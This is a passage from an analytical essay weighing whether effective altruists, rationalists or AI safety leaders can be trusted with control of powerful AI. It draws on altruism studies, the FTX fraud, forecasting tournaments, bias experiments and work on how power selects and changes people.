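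Among the effective altruists, though, neither broad moral concern nor impartiality predicted how much time or money they reported giving. These attitudes might matter less than they seem to, or the result might just reflect the sample, which had less variation to explain because nearly everyone in it was committed to the cause. In a task where they directed a real $1 donation to either a more effective or a less effective charity, broad moral concern predicted their choices but impartiality did not. They gave up none of their own money, so the task measures priorities more than generosity.

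The Giving What We Can pledge provides better evidence of generosity. People who take it promise to give at least 10% of their lifetime income to effective charities. *Who gives effectively?*, a survey of 536 people, compared pledge-takers with others from the same countries. Pledge-takers had wider moral concern and were more open-minded. They were also better at recognising fear in photographs of faces, a skill that is harder to fake than an answer on a questionnaire.

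Some people concerned about AI have risked most of their wealth for their principles, or pledged to give it away. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the threat to take them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge costs them no money until they fulfil it, but breaking such a public promise would be embarrassing.

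Together, these studies are good evidence that effective altruists care more about distant strangers than most people do, and that some of them make considerable sacrifices to act on it. It would be cynical to treat all of this as public relations. But the evidence concerns averages among people who volunteered for surveys, and none of the studies sampled the leaders of a frontier developer. Whoever runs such a company has also competed for years for money and senior positions, and that competition might favour quite different people.

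### Elite students and technology founders

Several experiments have tested people who are likely to reach such positions. The economist Raymond Fisman, the law professor Daniel Markovits and two colleagues published one in *Science* in 2015, and Fisman and Markovits described it for Slate (2015). Participants divided real money between themselves and an anonymous stranger. The researchers varied how much the stranger received for each dollar given up, from 10 cents to $10. Participants who always kept everything counted as selfish. Those who gave more when each dollar brought the stranger more counted as caring about efficiency, meaning the total that both people received. Those who kept the two shares level, even when this shrank the total, counted as caring about equality.

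According to The Practice's *Economic Inequality* (2015), researchers compared an elite sample of 208 Yale Law School students with 309 people broadly representative of Americans aged 40 and under. The Yale students were about twice as likely to be selfish. Almost 80% of them favoured efficiency over equality, compared with just under half of the general sample. They identified as Democrats rather than Republicans by more than 10 to 1, though the Democratic Party presents itself as the party of economic equality.

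Only the finding about selfishness is evidence against the students' benevolence. An effective altruist would recommend giving more when a dollar does more good, and a person can favour efficiency out of concern for everybody. Elite status alone does not explain the selfishness, because Berkeley undergraduates, whom the researchers treated as a less extreme elite, were more likely to be selfish than the Yale students. How someone divides small sums in an experiment may not predict how they would govern, but the students who favoured equality were more likely to take jobs at non-profits, which suggests that the choices are related to behaviour outside the experiment.

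Studies of other elite students have found similar results. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, found that MBA students at an Ivy League university divided earnings much more unequally than the average American did, whether the inequality came from luck or merit. In another experiment, medical students were substantially less altruistic than the average American, and students at top-ranked medical schools were less altruistic than those at lower-ranked ones. Selective institutions may admit fewer altruists or discourage altruism in the people they admit, and either would be a reason to doubt that the most successful people are also the kindest.

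Technology founders are a partial exception. In a study published in 2019, the political scientist David Broockman and colleagues surveyed more than 600 technology entrepreneurs and found that they supported redistribution, liberal social policies and free trade, but were conservative about regulating business, a combination rare among other economic elites. A founder can sincerely want higher taxes to help the poor and still want the government to leave their company alone, and the second preference matters more for the control of AI. Opinion in the industry may have shifted since the study.

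### Giving up money and giving up power

If a group's members give away large parts of their income, that is some reason to think they would use power for others, though not necessarily that they would give it up. People who live modestly and donate the rest are less likely than most to use powerful AI to enrich themselves, which is one of the things outsiders reasonably fear.

But someone who gives money away usually decides where it goes. Choosing the recipient well is central to effective altruism, so effective altruists who donate are partly acting on their own judgement. Someone who gives up power lets other people decide, including people they think are mistaken. Amodei and his co-founders could give away 80% of their wealth and still decide how Anthropic trains Claude. Kokotajlo was ready to lose money to keep his freedom to speak.

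Benevolence can be a reason to hold on to power. A selfish ruler might retire in exchange for enough money and a safe place to live, but a ruler who wants to help humanity, and who believes that any successor would do it worse, will see retirement as abandoning the people who need help. The comparative version of the argument from character encourages this thinking among the group's members, because it implies that the alternatives to them are worse. Power may also change the people who hold it, a separate question that psychologists have studied in the laboratory.

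The organ donors are perhaps the closest parallel to people giving up power, since they do not choose who receives the gift. However, they give up control over only one gift, on one occasion. Law and colleagues found that effective altruists value deference to authority less than other people do. This could make them more willing to defy a reckless employer, but also less willing to accept an outside body's decision when they think it is wrong.

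None of the studies above tested whether altruists will hand a decision to people who disagree with them. Paying for malaria nets is admirable, but it is a different kind of sacrifice from giving up control. Relevant evidence would include cases of leaders accepting an outside veto, supporting laws that bind their own company, or stepping down when their term ends.

### Sam Bankman-Fried and FTX

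Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019 and became effective altruism's most famous donor. He practised "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate the income, and said he would give away nearly all of his fortune. In 2022 his foundation committed more than $100 million to projects intended to improve the long-term future, including work on AI safety.

FTX collapsed that November. It had let Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned, take billions of dollars in customer deposits. The money went to investments, loan repayments, property and political donations. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following March.

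Some people concluded that his altruism had been false. In messages to the journalist Kelsey Piper soon after the collapse, he described talk about ethics as a game people play to be liked. He had also lived in an expensive penthouse in the Bahamas while cultivating an image of frugality. On this reading, he was an ordinary fraudster posing as an altruist, and his case is no evidence of how real altruists behave. It does show how hard they are to identify, because he had given away real money and fooled people who had known him for years.

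Others think his altruism was real and had no limits. He reportedly gave away about half his salary in his first job, before he had a reputation or an exchange to promote. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty to her part in the fraud, testified that he called himself a utilitarian, someone who thinks the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. She said he did not think that view could justify rules against lying and stealing.

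Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk fits this reading. In a March 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen offered him an imaginary bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of losing the one we have. Bankman-Fried was willing to take it repeatedly. Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so someone who cares only about the average outcome would always find the bet slightly favourable. After ten rounds the expected number is 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22 Earths, but the chance that any Earth is left is 0.51¹⁰ ≈ 0.0012, or about 1 in 840. Someone could keep taking this bet out of concern for everyone, and would almost certainly kill them all without having asked them.

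The evidence doesn't settle which reading is right. Bankman-Fried's statements to Piper are hard to rely on because he was in disgrace and had many reasons to shape his story, and Ellison was testifying as a cooperating witness. Both readings may be partly true. He might have started with sincere aims and gradually become better at finding altruistic reasons for whatever he wanted to do. If so, he would be an example of the toxic rationalisation that Schwitzgebel and Rust looked for but did not find among ethicists in general.

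The second reading, that he was sincere, is the bigger problem for the argument from character. If he was a fake, people who rely on the argument need a better way to detect fakes. But finding someone who cared even more about strangers would not have helped if he was sincere, because he lacked integrity, which donors and charities could not judge from his generosity alone. His customers needed him to leave their deposits alone even if he could think of a better use for them. There had been a warning in 2018, when a group of Alameda's staff, including a co-founder, quit partly over its handling of risk and business ethics.

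A single fraud can't show that effective altruists are less honest than other people, but the survey by Law and colleagues gives some broader reason for concern. Effective altruists scored 0.96 standard deviations higher than the general population on willingness to accept "instrumental harm" (harming a few people to benefit many). If scores in both groups follow a bell curve of the same width, the average effective altruist accepts it more than about 83% of the general population do. Effective altruists also valued reciprocity and property rights less. These are questionnaire answers, and Law and colleagues caution that some respondents may have been signalling that they are good consequentialists (people who judge actions by their results), with no intention of harming anyone. The movement's founding texts explicitly reject instrumental harm.

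The willingness to break rules may come more from wanting to maximise good results than from caring about strangers. In the study that developed the two altruism scales, expansive altruism had almost no correlation with accepting instrumental harm among ordinary Americans (0.02), while effectiveness focus did correlate with it (0.34). The organ donors in Law and colleagues' study also cared unusually widely, but they accepted instrumental harm no more than the general population did and valued reciprocity about as much. People like them might be safer to trust with power than people who score higher on impartiality.

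### When sincere people disagree

Even kind and honest people have different ideas of what is good. Among the 226 effective altruists in the earlier survey, 48% gave priority to reducing existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential) and to the long-term future, 34% to global poverty and 12% to animal welfare. If they controlled a powerful AI, they could all be benevolent and still disagree about whether it should first cure diseases that are killing people now or work on making extinction slightly less likely.

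Their disagreements with everyone else are more fundamental. One item on the expansive altruism scale measures agreement that the suffering of all beings matters roughly the same, whatever their species. Someone who disagrees gets a lower score, even if they have devoted their life to caring for sick neighbours. Law and colleagues found that effective altruists felt less moral concern for friends and family than the other two groups did. An impartial altruist may see this as removing a bias, but many people would say that a parent who cares no more for their own child than for a stranger's is missing something important about love.

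A defender can reply that benevolence includes concern for strangers, and that effective altruists have more of it in this sense. That seems right, but people who care about strangers can still disagree about how to weigh one person's good against another's. In the Yale experiment, most of the law students chose efficiency over equality when the two conflicted, whereas the general sample was about evenly split. Suppose that a powerful AI could make the average person far richer but would also greatly widen the gap between rich and poor. A group of well-meaning graduates might use it this way at once, without expecting half the country to object.

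AI experts also differ from the public about AI itself. In surveys of 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 American adults, published by the Pew Research Center in 2025, 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The gap may come partly from different factual beliefs, since experts know more about what the systems can do, and partly from different positions, since experts are more likely to get rich from AI than to lose their jobs to it. Experts could differ from the public in both ways and still care as much about other people.

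In the same surveys, 56% of the experts and 58% of the public worried more about the government regulating AI too little than too much. So although the experts were much more optimistic than the public about the technology, most did not want to leave it to the industry.

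## Whether any group's members judge better

The other half of premise 2 concerns rationality. A group in control of powerful AI would need several kinds of good judgement. It would need technical expertise to understand how its systems might fail, and forecasting skill to estimate the effects of releasing them. Its members would have to resist bias from the wording of a question or from what they stood to gain. They would also need moral judgement to decide whose interests should give way when they conflict. Researchers have measured most of these abilities separately, and people who excel at one are often ordinary at another. People who make the argument from character tend to lump them all together as being smart.

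### Experts and superforecasters

Over about two decades, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that, on average, they did little better than random guessing and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Famous experts tended to do worse than obscure ones. Experts who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

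Some people do forecast well. In a tournament that a US intelligence research agency funded from 2011 to 2015, Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues asked thousands of volunteers for the probabilities of events in world politics. They scored each answer by squaring its distance from what happened, so lower scores were better. Someone who gives 80% to an event that then occurs scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers called the top 2% each year "superforecasters". They stayed well ahead the following year, whereas people who had merely been lucky would have fallen back towards the average. This supports the argument from character, because it means that at least one kind of judgement is real, lasts for years and can be checked by outsiders.

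But most of those questions had answers within about a year. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran a tournament on threats to humanity's survival. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that the tournament brought superforecasters together with experts on those threats. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The two groups argued for months, but the gap barely narrowed.

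By 2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. Individually, though, they did not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slowly changing quantities, for which such rules work well.

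AI progress surprised both groups, and it surprised the superforecasters more. They had given a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did, and the experts had given 8.6%. Across four tests of AI ability, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the actual results and the experts gave 24.6%. The experts' deeper knowledge may not explain this difference, because they also expected more progress than the superforecasters in green technology, and there they were further from the truth. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50, but the actual figure was $7.50. Perhaps people who study a technology tend to expect more of it, which makes their forecasts more accurate when progress is fast.

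The organisers also checked whether the more accurate forecasters held any particular view of the long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero. So good short-term forecasts can't show that a group is right about those risks, whether it thinks AI is very likely to cause a catastrophe or dismisses the danger.

### Who saw AI progress coming

In 2025 the institute began surveying a larger panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. So far the panel seems to have underestimated near-term progress. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according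 to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*. The set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant solving five.

Something similar happened in spring 2026, when the panel forecast the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Task length was measured by how long a human expert takes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for the experts and 3.5 for the superforecasters. Before the survey closed, a preview of an Anthropic model had already reached 3.1 hours. Superforecasters had by then responded to their earlier errors by raising their estimate of AI's eventual impact about twice as much as the experts had.

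People with views common in the AI safety community did better on some of these questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

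| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on open-ended machine-learning research problems (human expert baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics problems solved | 40% | 40.7% |
| Real software problems fixed | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer tasks completed | 60% | 72.6% |
| Professional cybersecurity challenges solved | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
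| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The first two forecasts were almost exactly right, at a time when many well-informed people expected much slower progress. The last two were wrong by factors of about two and three. As Epoch AI points out, the forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from when predicting effects on the wider world. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. Anyone who controlled a powerful AI would constantly need to predict how voters, markets and criminals would respond to it, and skill at predicting test scores seems a poor guide to skill at that. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were also about as accurate as those who expected them later, so even the accurate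 forecasts did little to settle the larger disagreement.

Forecasting skill may soon be a weak reason to prefer any group of people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems now do about as well as the median of superforecasters' forecasts on an ongoing test, although the margins of error are wide. If this result holds, a legislature or a rival company could get similar forecasts from software.

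### Intelligence, training and bias

In 2012 the psychologists Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich studied the bias blind spot, the tendency to see more bias in other people than in oneself. They described well-known biases to several hundred students and asked how prone they and other students were to each. The students generally rated themselves as less biased than their peers. Students with higher cognitive ability did this as much as the rest, and if anything slightly more.

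Most biases are weaker in people with higher cognitive ability, though the blind spot is an exception. A LessWrong post, *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, makes this point to correct some journalists' reports that the finding shows clever people are more biased. An able student who claims to be less biased than average may therefore sometimes be right. But in the 2012 study, people without the blind spot were no better at avoiding the other biases.

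The bias blind spot gives even a group's own members reason to doubt premise 5. If intelligent people cannot see their own biases, a group's sincere belief in its own rationality is poor evidence that it is rational.

Rationalists might be an exception, since they study these biases in order to avoid them, and there is some evidence that they do. The Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation that grew out of the Singularity Institute, put five questions from the research on bias into LessWrong's 2012 survey of its readers. On the four questions that could be compared with published studies, readers showed less bias than people usually do, but still clear bias on two or three. Readers with closer ties to the community tended to do better, and differences in intelligence did not explain this.

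That is slight evidence in the community's favour. The readers volunteered, and someone who has read about a classic experiment may recognise the trick in it. Spotting a trick question is also easier than noticing that one's reasons for keeping control of an AI company are suspiciously convenient. The Center later surveyed people before its workshops and about a year afterwards, and they reported improvements in well-being and working habits. The survey had no control group and its results were mostly self-reported, so it is weak evidence about whether their judgement had improved.

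### Philosophers' moral judgements

Moral judgement is harder to score, because people don't agree on the correct answers. Researchers can still check whether people's answers change for reasons that should not matter. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral puzzles in different orders. One pair asked about killing one person to save five from a runaway boxcar, either by diverting it onto a sidetrack where one person stands or by pushing someone into its path. People were more likely to judge the two acts alike if they saw the pushing case first, and the order affected philosophers as much as the comparison groups.

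The order also affected whether the philosophers afterwards accepted general principles such as the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to use someone's death as a means of saving others than to cause it as a side effect. Such principles may therefore be less useful for correcting reactions to particular cases, since the same arbitrary order influenced both.

In a follow-up, *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. They added a problem in which a disease threatens 800 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, while the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800, so both save 200 on average. Other participants read the same options described by how many people would die. In studies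 of this kind, people tend to choose the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

The philosophers again did no better than the other academics. Expertise on these problems did not help, and neither did having a stable opinion beforehand or being told to consider other ways of describing the case. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later research has confirmed the pattern.

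But a forced pause of 15 seconds is a weak test of reflection. Philosophers normally develop their views over years and publish them for others to attack, which might remove many such errors. The experiments do show that skill at one kind of reasoning doesn't guarantee skill at another. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite earlier studies in which philosophers did unusually well on simple mathematical puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and philosophy graduate students were unusually good at evaluating arguments, but those strengths did not prevent the errors in these experiments. In another study they cite, the wording of the disease problem affected intelligence analysts more than college students.

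### Karnofsky's test

The Singularity Institute planned to have a small team build a Friendly AI. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, read most of the institute's public arguments and responded in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He wrote that the institute and its supporters often implied that they were more rational than other people, and that he knew of no compelling evidence for this.

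Supporters had pointed Karnofsky to the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality. He had enjoyed them and agreed with nearly all of what they said. But he thought they no more demonstrated rationality than good essays about basketball would demonstrate skill at playing it. He wanted to see achievements that outsiders could recognise, such as successful businesses, prestigious awards, clear innovations, or wealth and power. Yudkowsky himself had warned against defining the rationalist as anyone other than the person "smiling from on top of a giant heap of utility".

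By that standard the institute did badly. It had few impressive endorsements and, in Karnofsky's view, had passed up chances to test itself. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, 22% of its budget for the year. He also predicted that a group that overrated its own rationality would blame disagreement on its critics' inferior reasoning, hire people who shared its preconceptions, and trust its untested theories too much. He thought several of these things were already happening. Yet he praised the staff's sincere wish to help the world, so he roughly accepted premise 2's claim of benevolence but rejected its claim of rationality.

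Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, agreed that most of the complaints were either correct, especially those about past organisational competence, or ones the institute had not answered in clear writing. In the comments on Karnofsky's essay, he described comprehensive changes under way. But he objected to the test, arguing that rationality predicts success only weakly and only when other things are equal. Karnofsky replied that it predicts success strongly among people as privileged as the institute's supporters. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a supporter of the institute, had already offered an endorsement in a conversation published by GiveWell (2011). He quoted Google's lead AGI developer telling others in the field that they "really should listen" to Yudkowsky.

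Karnofsky was right to ask for evidence that outsiders could check, but wealth and power are a dubious measure of judgement. They depend heavily on luck, and people worried about extinction might reasonably pursue other goals. Sam Bankman-Fried would also have scored very well on this measure in 2021. A better test is whether a group makes predictions it would be embarrassed to get wrong, and changes course when they fail.

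Karnofsky's predictions also had mixed success. He thought advanced AI would probably work as a "tool" like Google Maps, which suggests routes and leaves the driving to the user. He was more than 90% confident that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would come to seem nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. Companies now build both tools and AI agents that act on their own, and whether those agents have the goals their developers intended is a central problem in AI safety. In 2016 Karnofsky announced that he now took the risks of advanced AI much more seriously. The less accomplished group had been closer to the truth about the importance of the problem.

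### Early about the problem

The best evidence that the rationalists have good judgement is that they took advanced AI seriously long before most academics, investors or governments did. They followed an argument to a conclusion that sounded ridiculous at the time and earned them little money or respect.

How much should this raise anyone's opinion of them? Suppose, purely for illustration, that a reader starts with a 10% chance that such a group has exceptional judgement. She thinks an exceptional group would have had a 60% chance of spotting the problem early, and an ordinary group of enthusiasts a 10% chance. Her new estimate should be

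(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.06 ÷ 0.15 = 40%.

This is a large increase, though exceptional judgement is still less likely than not. The increase should probably be smaller, because many small groups have warned about many different dangers, and people now pay attention to this one partly because events bore out its warning. People fascinated by intelligent machines were also likely to think about them early, whether or not they reasoned well.

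People who recognise a danger may also not know what to do about it. Those who agreed that AI could be catastrophic later favoured conflicting plans. Some wanted a small team to build a safe system first, some founded companies to compete at the frontier, and others want to stop development altogether. These plans cannot all be wise, so some of the people who saw the danger early chose an unwise response.

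A group can foresee a technology correctly and still misjudge the effect of talking about it. To choose a remedy, it has to predict how competitors, investors and governments will react, and early warnings can also provoke a reaction. Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel, who became one of DeepMind's first investors, around the Singularity Institute's annual conference in 2010. Some members of the AI safety community now think that by drawing attention to AGI they encouraged other people to race towards it. It is hard to know how much difference this made.

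Remedies also need testing. Karnofsky imagined that the institute had a seemingly airtight argument for the safety of its AI, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. He still put the chance of disaster at more than 90% if the AI was then switched on, because complex plans usually fail without feedback. He quoted a LessWrong comment in which Wei Dai compared the task to cryptography, where, even after decades of research, proofs that a system is secure often turn out to be mistaken. Karnofsky thought the comparison understated the risks. He admitted that he had no tight argument for his guess of 90%, but if it was even roughly right, brilliant people would be much safer if they could discover their mistakes before those mistakes became irreversible.

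### Able groups and diverse groups

The argument from character assumes that the best way to get good decisions is to choose the best people. The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page challenged this in 2004 with a mathematical model. They placed 2,000 points round a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. A problem-solver searches for a high value using three step lengths, such as 3, 7 and 11. It moves whenever a step lands on a higher value and stops when none of the three steps does. With step lengths from 1 to 12, there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible solvers.

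Hong and Page compared teams of the ten best individual problem solvers with teams of ten chosen at random. Each member started from wherever the others had got stuck. The random teams found solutions with an average value of about 94.5, and the teams of top performers averaged about 92.6. The top performers used similar steps, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

The two economists also proved a theorem. They assumed that solvers never move to a worse answer, that no solver always finds the best answer, and that wherever one solver gets stuck, another in the population can make progress. If one draws enough solvers from this population and keeps only the top performers, the team will consist of copies of the best solver, all stuck at the same points. A large enough random team will almost certainly include someone who can make progress wherever another member gets stuck.

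In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem was false as stated and nearly trivial once repaired. It compares many copies of one person with a team that, by assumption, contains everyone it needs. She also argued that the simulation showed only that randomness is useful, which computer scientists already knew. The philosopher Daniel Singer later defended Hong and Page on this second point, arguing that random selection helps because it produces varied teams. But Singer, Patrick Grim and colleagues found that diversity's advantage depends on the problem. When neighbouring points have similar values, so that what someone learns in one place is useful nearby, teams of the best performers can do better than diverse ones.

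Thompson's criticism seems right about the theorem, which can't show that a random group of citizens would run an AI laboratory better than its engineers. A simpler reason to include people who think differently is that their errors partly cancel out. Suppose three people estimate a company's revenue at $30 billion, $50 billion and $100 billion, and the true figure is $50 billion. Their squared errors are 400, 0 and 2,500, an average of about 967. The average of their estimates is $60 billion, with a squared error of 100. The difference, about 867, is the variance of their estimates, which measures how much they disagree. In the existential risk tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute similarly found that the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

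Combining opinions does little to correct a mistake that nearly everyone shares, such as the underestimate of AI progress in the tournament. A company that hires mainly people who already agree with its view of AI may gain ability but lose some of the protection against mistakes that comes from combining different opinions.

Hong and Page's solvers also agree about which answers are better, since each point on the circle has the same value for all of them. This describes engineers searching a system for security flaws reasonably well, because they would agree that an outsider who finds a flaw they missed has helped. It describes people deciding how to share the wealth that powerful AI creates poorly, since they may disagree about what counts as an improvement.

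## Who rises to power, and what power does to them

Even if a group's members are kinder and wiser than most people, whoever ends up controlling a powerful AI is unlikely to be an average member. The few who get there will have competed for the position, and holding it may change them. The argument from character depends on their good traits lasting (premise 3) and on outsiders being able to tell that they had those traits in the first place (premise 5). Competition for control makes both conditions harder to meet, because it favours certain people and everyone who takes part learns what to say.

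### Who competes for control, and who wins

Imagine that 5% of a community's members would put power ahead of almost anything else, and that each of them is ten times as likely as any other member to end up running its leading organisation. These numbers are invented, but they show how selection works. The chance that one of these people runs it is

(0.05 × 10) ÷ (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.5 ÷ 1.45 ≈ 34%.

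Someone who surveyed the members would correctly find that 95% of them are not like this. Ambition isn't a vice in itself, since a person can want to run an organisation because they would do it well. But decency sometimes leads people to drop out of these contests, for example because they refuse to undermine a colleague or feel uneasy about promoting themselves.

As the rewards of a position grow, selection for people who want those rewards probably gets stronger. The motives of people who worked on AI safety when it brought them little money or respect are easier to trust than the motives of those who joined after it began to lead to senior posts at rich companies.

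A group that prefers to hire and fund people who share its values also rewards people for professing those values. Some of them will be lying, but others will be sincere. An ambitious person who spends years among people who worry about extinction, and whose career depends on their approval, may come to believe most of what they believe, and perhaps also that the world would be safer with him in charge. His sincerity would be little evidence of what he would do if the cause required him to step aside.

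### Ngo's claim about the AI safety community

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, argued that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking". He meant that it tends to do things that significantly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, recruits students, and tries to shape the values of AI systems. It also favours giving jobs and grants to people who worry about AI risk.

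Ngo thought that this community seeks power more than most advocacy groups do, though he did not accuse anyone of being selfish and accepted that nobody can get much done without some power. Its members tend to judge actions by their results, and gaining power is an obvious way to get results. They also feel an unusual sense of urgency and responsibility, since many expect the rest of the world to act too late.

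This matters for premise 5 because someone who gathers power to protect the world and someone who gathers it for themselves will do many of the same things for years, so outsiders find it hard to know how far to trust the stated motive. Ngo observed that outsiders often ignore the stated motive and look at who would gain power. He thought this was a useful habit because people often invent justifications after the fact.

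Several commenters objected. One thought Ngo's definition of power-seeking was so broad that it might cover a woman who goes to a networking event because she hopes to work on housing policy. They also suspected him of switching between a bold claim, that gaining any influence provokes resistance, and a modest one, that some ways of gaining it have bigger downsides than people realise. Ngo replied that going to one event is not power-seeking, just as one grain of sand is not a heap, but that it is power-seeking to take every opportunity to pitch oneself to the most powerful people available. That seems a fair defence of the concept, but it doesn't establish that the AI safety community behaves this way more than other movements do. Another commenter reasonably asked for a more rigorous comparison with, for example, climate campaigners.

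A third commenter thought that the community does need people much like its own members in power. Ngo suspected bias, because human minds so easily reach the conclusion "we must have more power". The commenter replied that their own biases pushed them the other way, and that they wanted any gain in power to come with limits on its future use. They admitted that without such limits, the plan would amount to trusting that the right people would stay in control until somebody worked out what to do with the power, and they did not think this justified confidence.

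A later reviewer gave the essay a score of zero. They thought it underestimated how hard it would be to keep AI safety from becoming a partisan issue in the United States, but did not dispute its facts. That criticism applies to Ngo's practical advice and doesn't make motives any easier to judge.

Ngo also predicted that selection would get worse. There had been few struggles over AI because most people did not yet see control of it as an important kind of power. He expected people who are "extremely good at winning" such struggles to join in once that changed. In the comments, he said that a movement seeking power has to recruit politically skilled people, who then undermine its altruistic and truth-seeking culture. If he is right, a group might have to choose between keeping its good values and winning control.

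### What fine words and sacrifices are worth as evidence

How much should an outsider learn from a leadership's good words? Take another invented case, in which 20% of the leaderships that might control a powerful AI would use it well. Good leaderships profess public spirit 95% of the time and the others 60% of the time. After hearing such a profession, an outsider should put the chance that the leadership is good at

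(0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.19 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 28%.

Claiming to be public-spirited raises the probability that a leadership is good by only eight percentage points, because most bad leaderships claim it too. The absence of this claim would be more informative, because a leadership that didn't make it would have only a 3% chance of being good.

Now suppose that the leadership does something costly, which good ones do 60% of the time and others 15% of the time. If the outsider starts again from 20%, the new probability is

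(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.12 ÷ 0.24 = 50%.

The sacrifice is better evidence than the claim because good leaderships are four times as likely as bad ones to make the sacrifice, but only about 1.6 times as likely to make the claim. Even so, half of the leaderships that made the sacrifice would misuse control.

The evidence also gets weaker once ambitious leaders learn that a particular sacrifice wins trust, because more of them will make it. If the share of bad leaderships that perform the act rose from 15% to 40%, the act would raise the probability only to 27%, slightly less than the profession did. Control of powerful AI might be worth so much that a purely selfish person would give up a fortune to get it, so giving away money is a better test of character when the prize is small. Giving up control is harder to fake, because a leader who gives outsiders an irrevocable power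 to dismiss him risks losing what an impostor would want most.

The starting level of confidence also matters. With the original numbers, someone who is 60% confident in a leadership before the sacrifice should be about 86% confident after it. A group's members and its critics can therefore reason correctly about the same sacrifice and still disagree about whether to trust the people who made it.

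### Experiments that give people power

The argument so far treats character as fixed, but power might also change people. This is hard to study in real leaders because, as Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues point out in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), people who are already corrupt may seek power. Corruption among office-holders could therefore come from who seeks office rather than from the effects of holding it. Experimenters avoid this problem by giving power to people at random.

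The most encouraging experiment for the argument from character is in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), by the management professor Katherine DeCelles and her colleagues. They measured people's "moral identity", or how important qualities such as being caring, fair and generous are to their sense of themselves. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts* describes how 102 undergraduates then wrote about either a time they had felt powerful or an ordinary day. Each could take up to ten points from a pool of 500 that they believed they shared with other people. Taking more points improved their odds in a $100 lottery, but the researchers would cancel the lottery if people took too many, and nobody knew the limit.

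Students who had written about an ordinary day took roughly 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Students who had written about feeling powerful took 7.5 points if their moral identity was weak and about 5.5 if it was strong. The researchers found a similar pattern in a survey of 173 working adults. Assertive people were more likely than passive ones to say that they had cheated their employer in the past week if their moral identity was weak, and less likely if it was strong.

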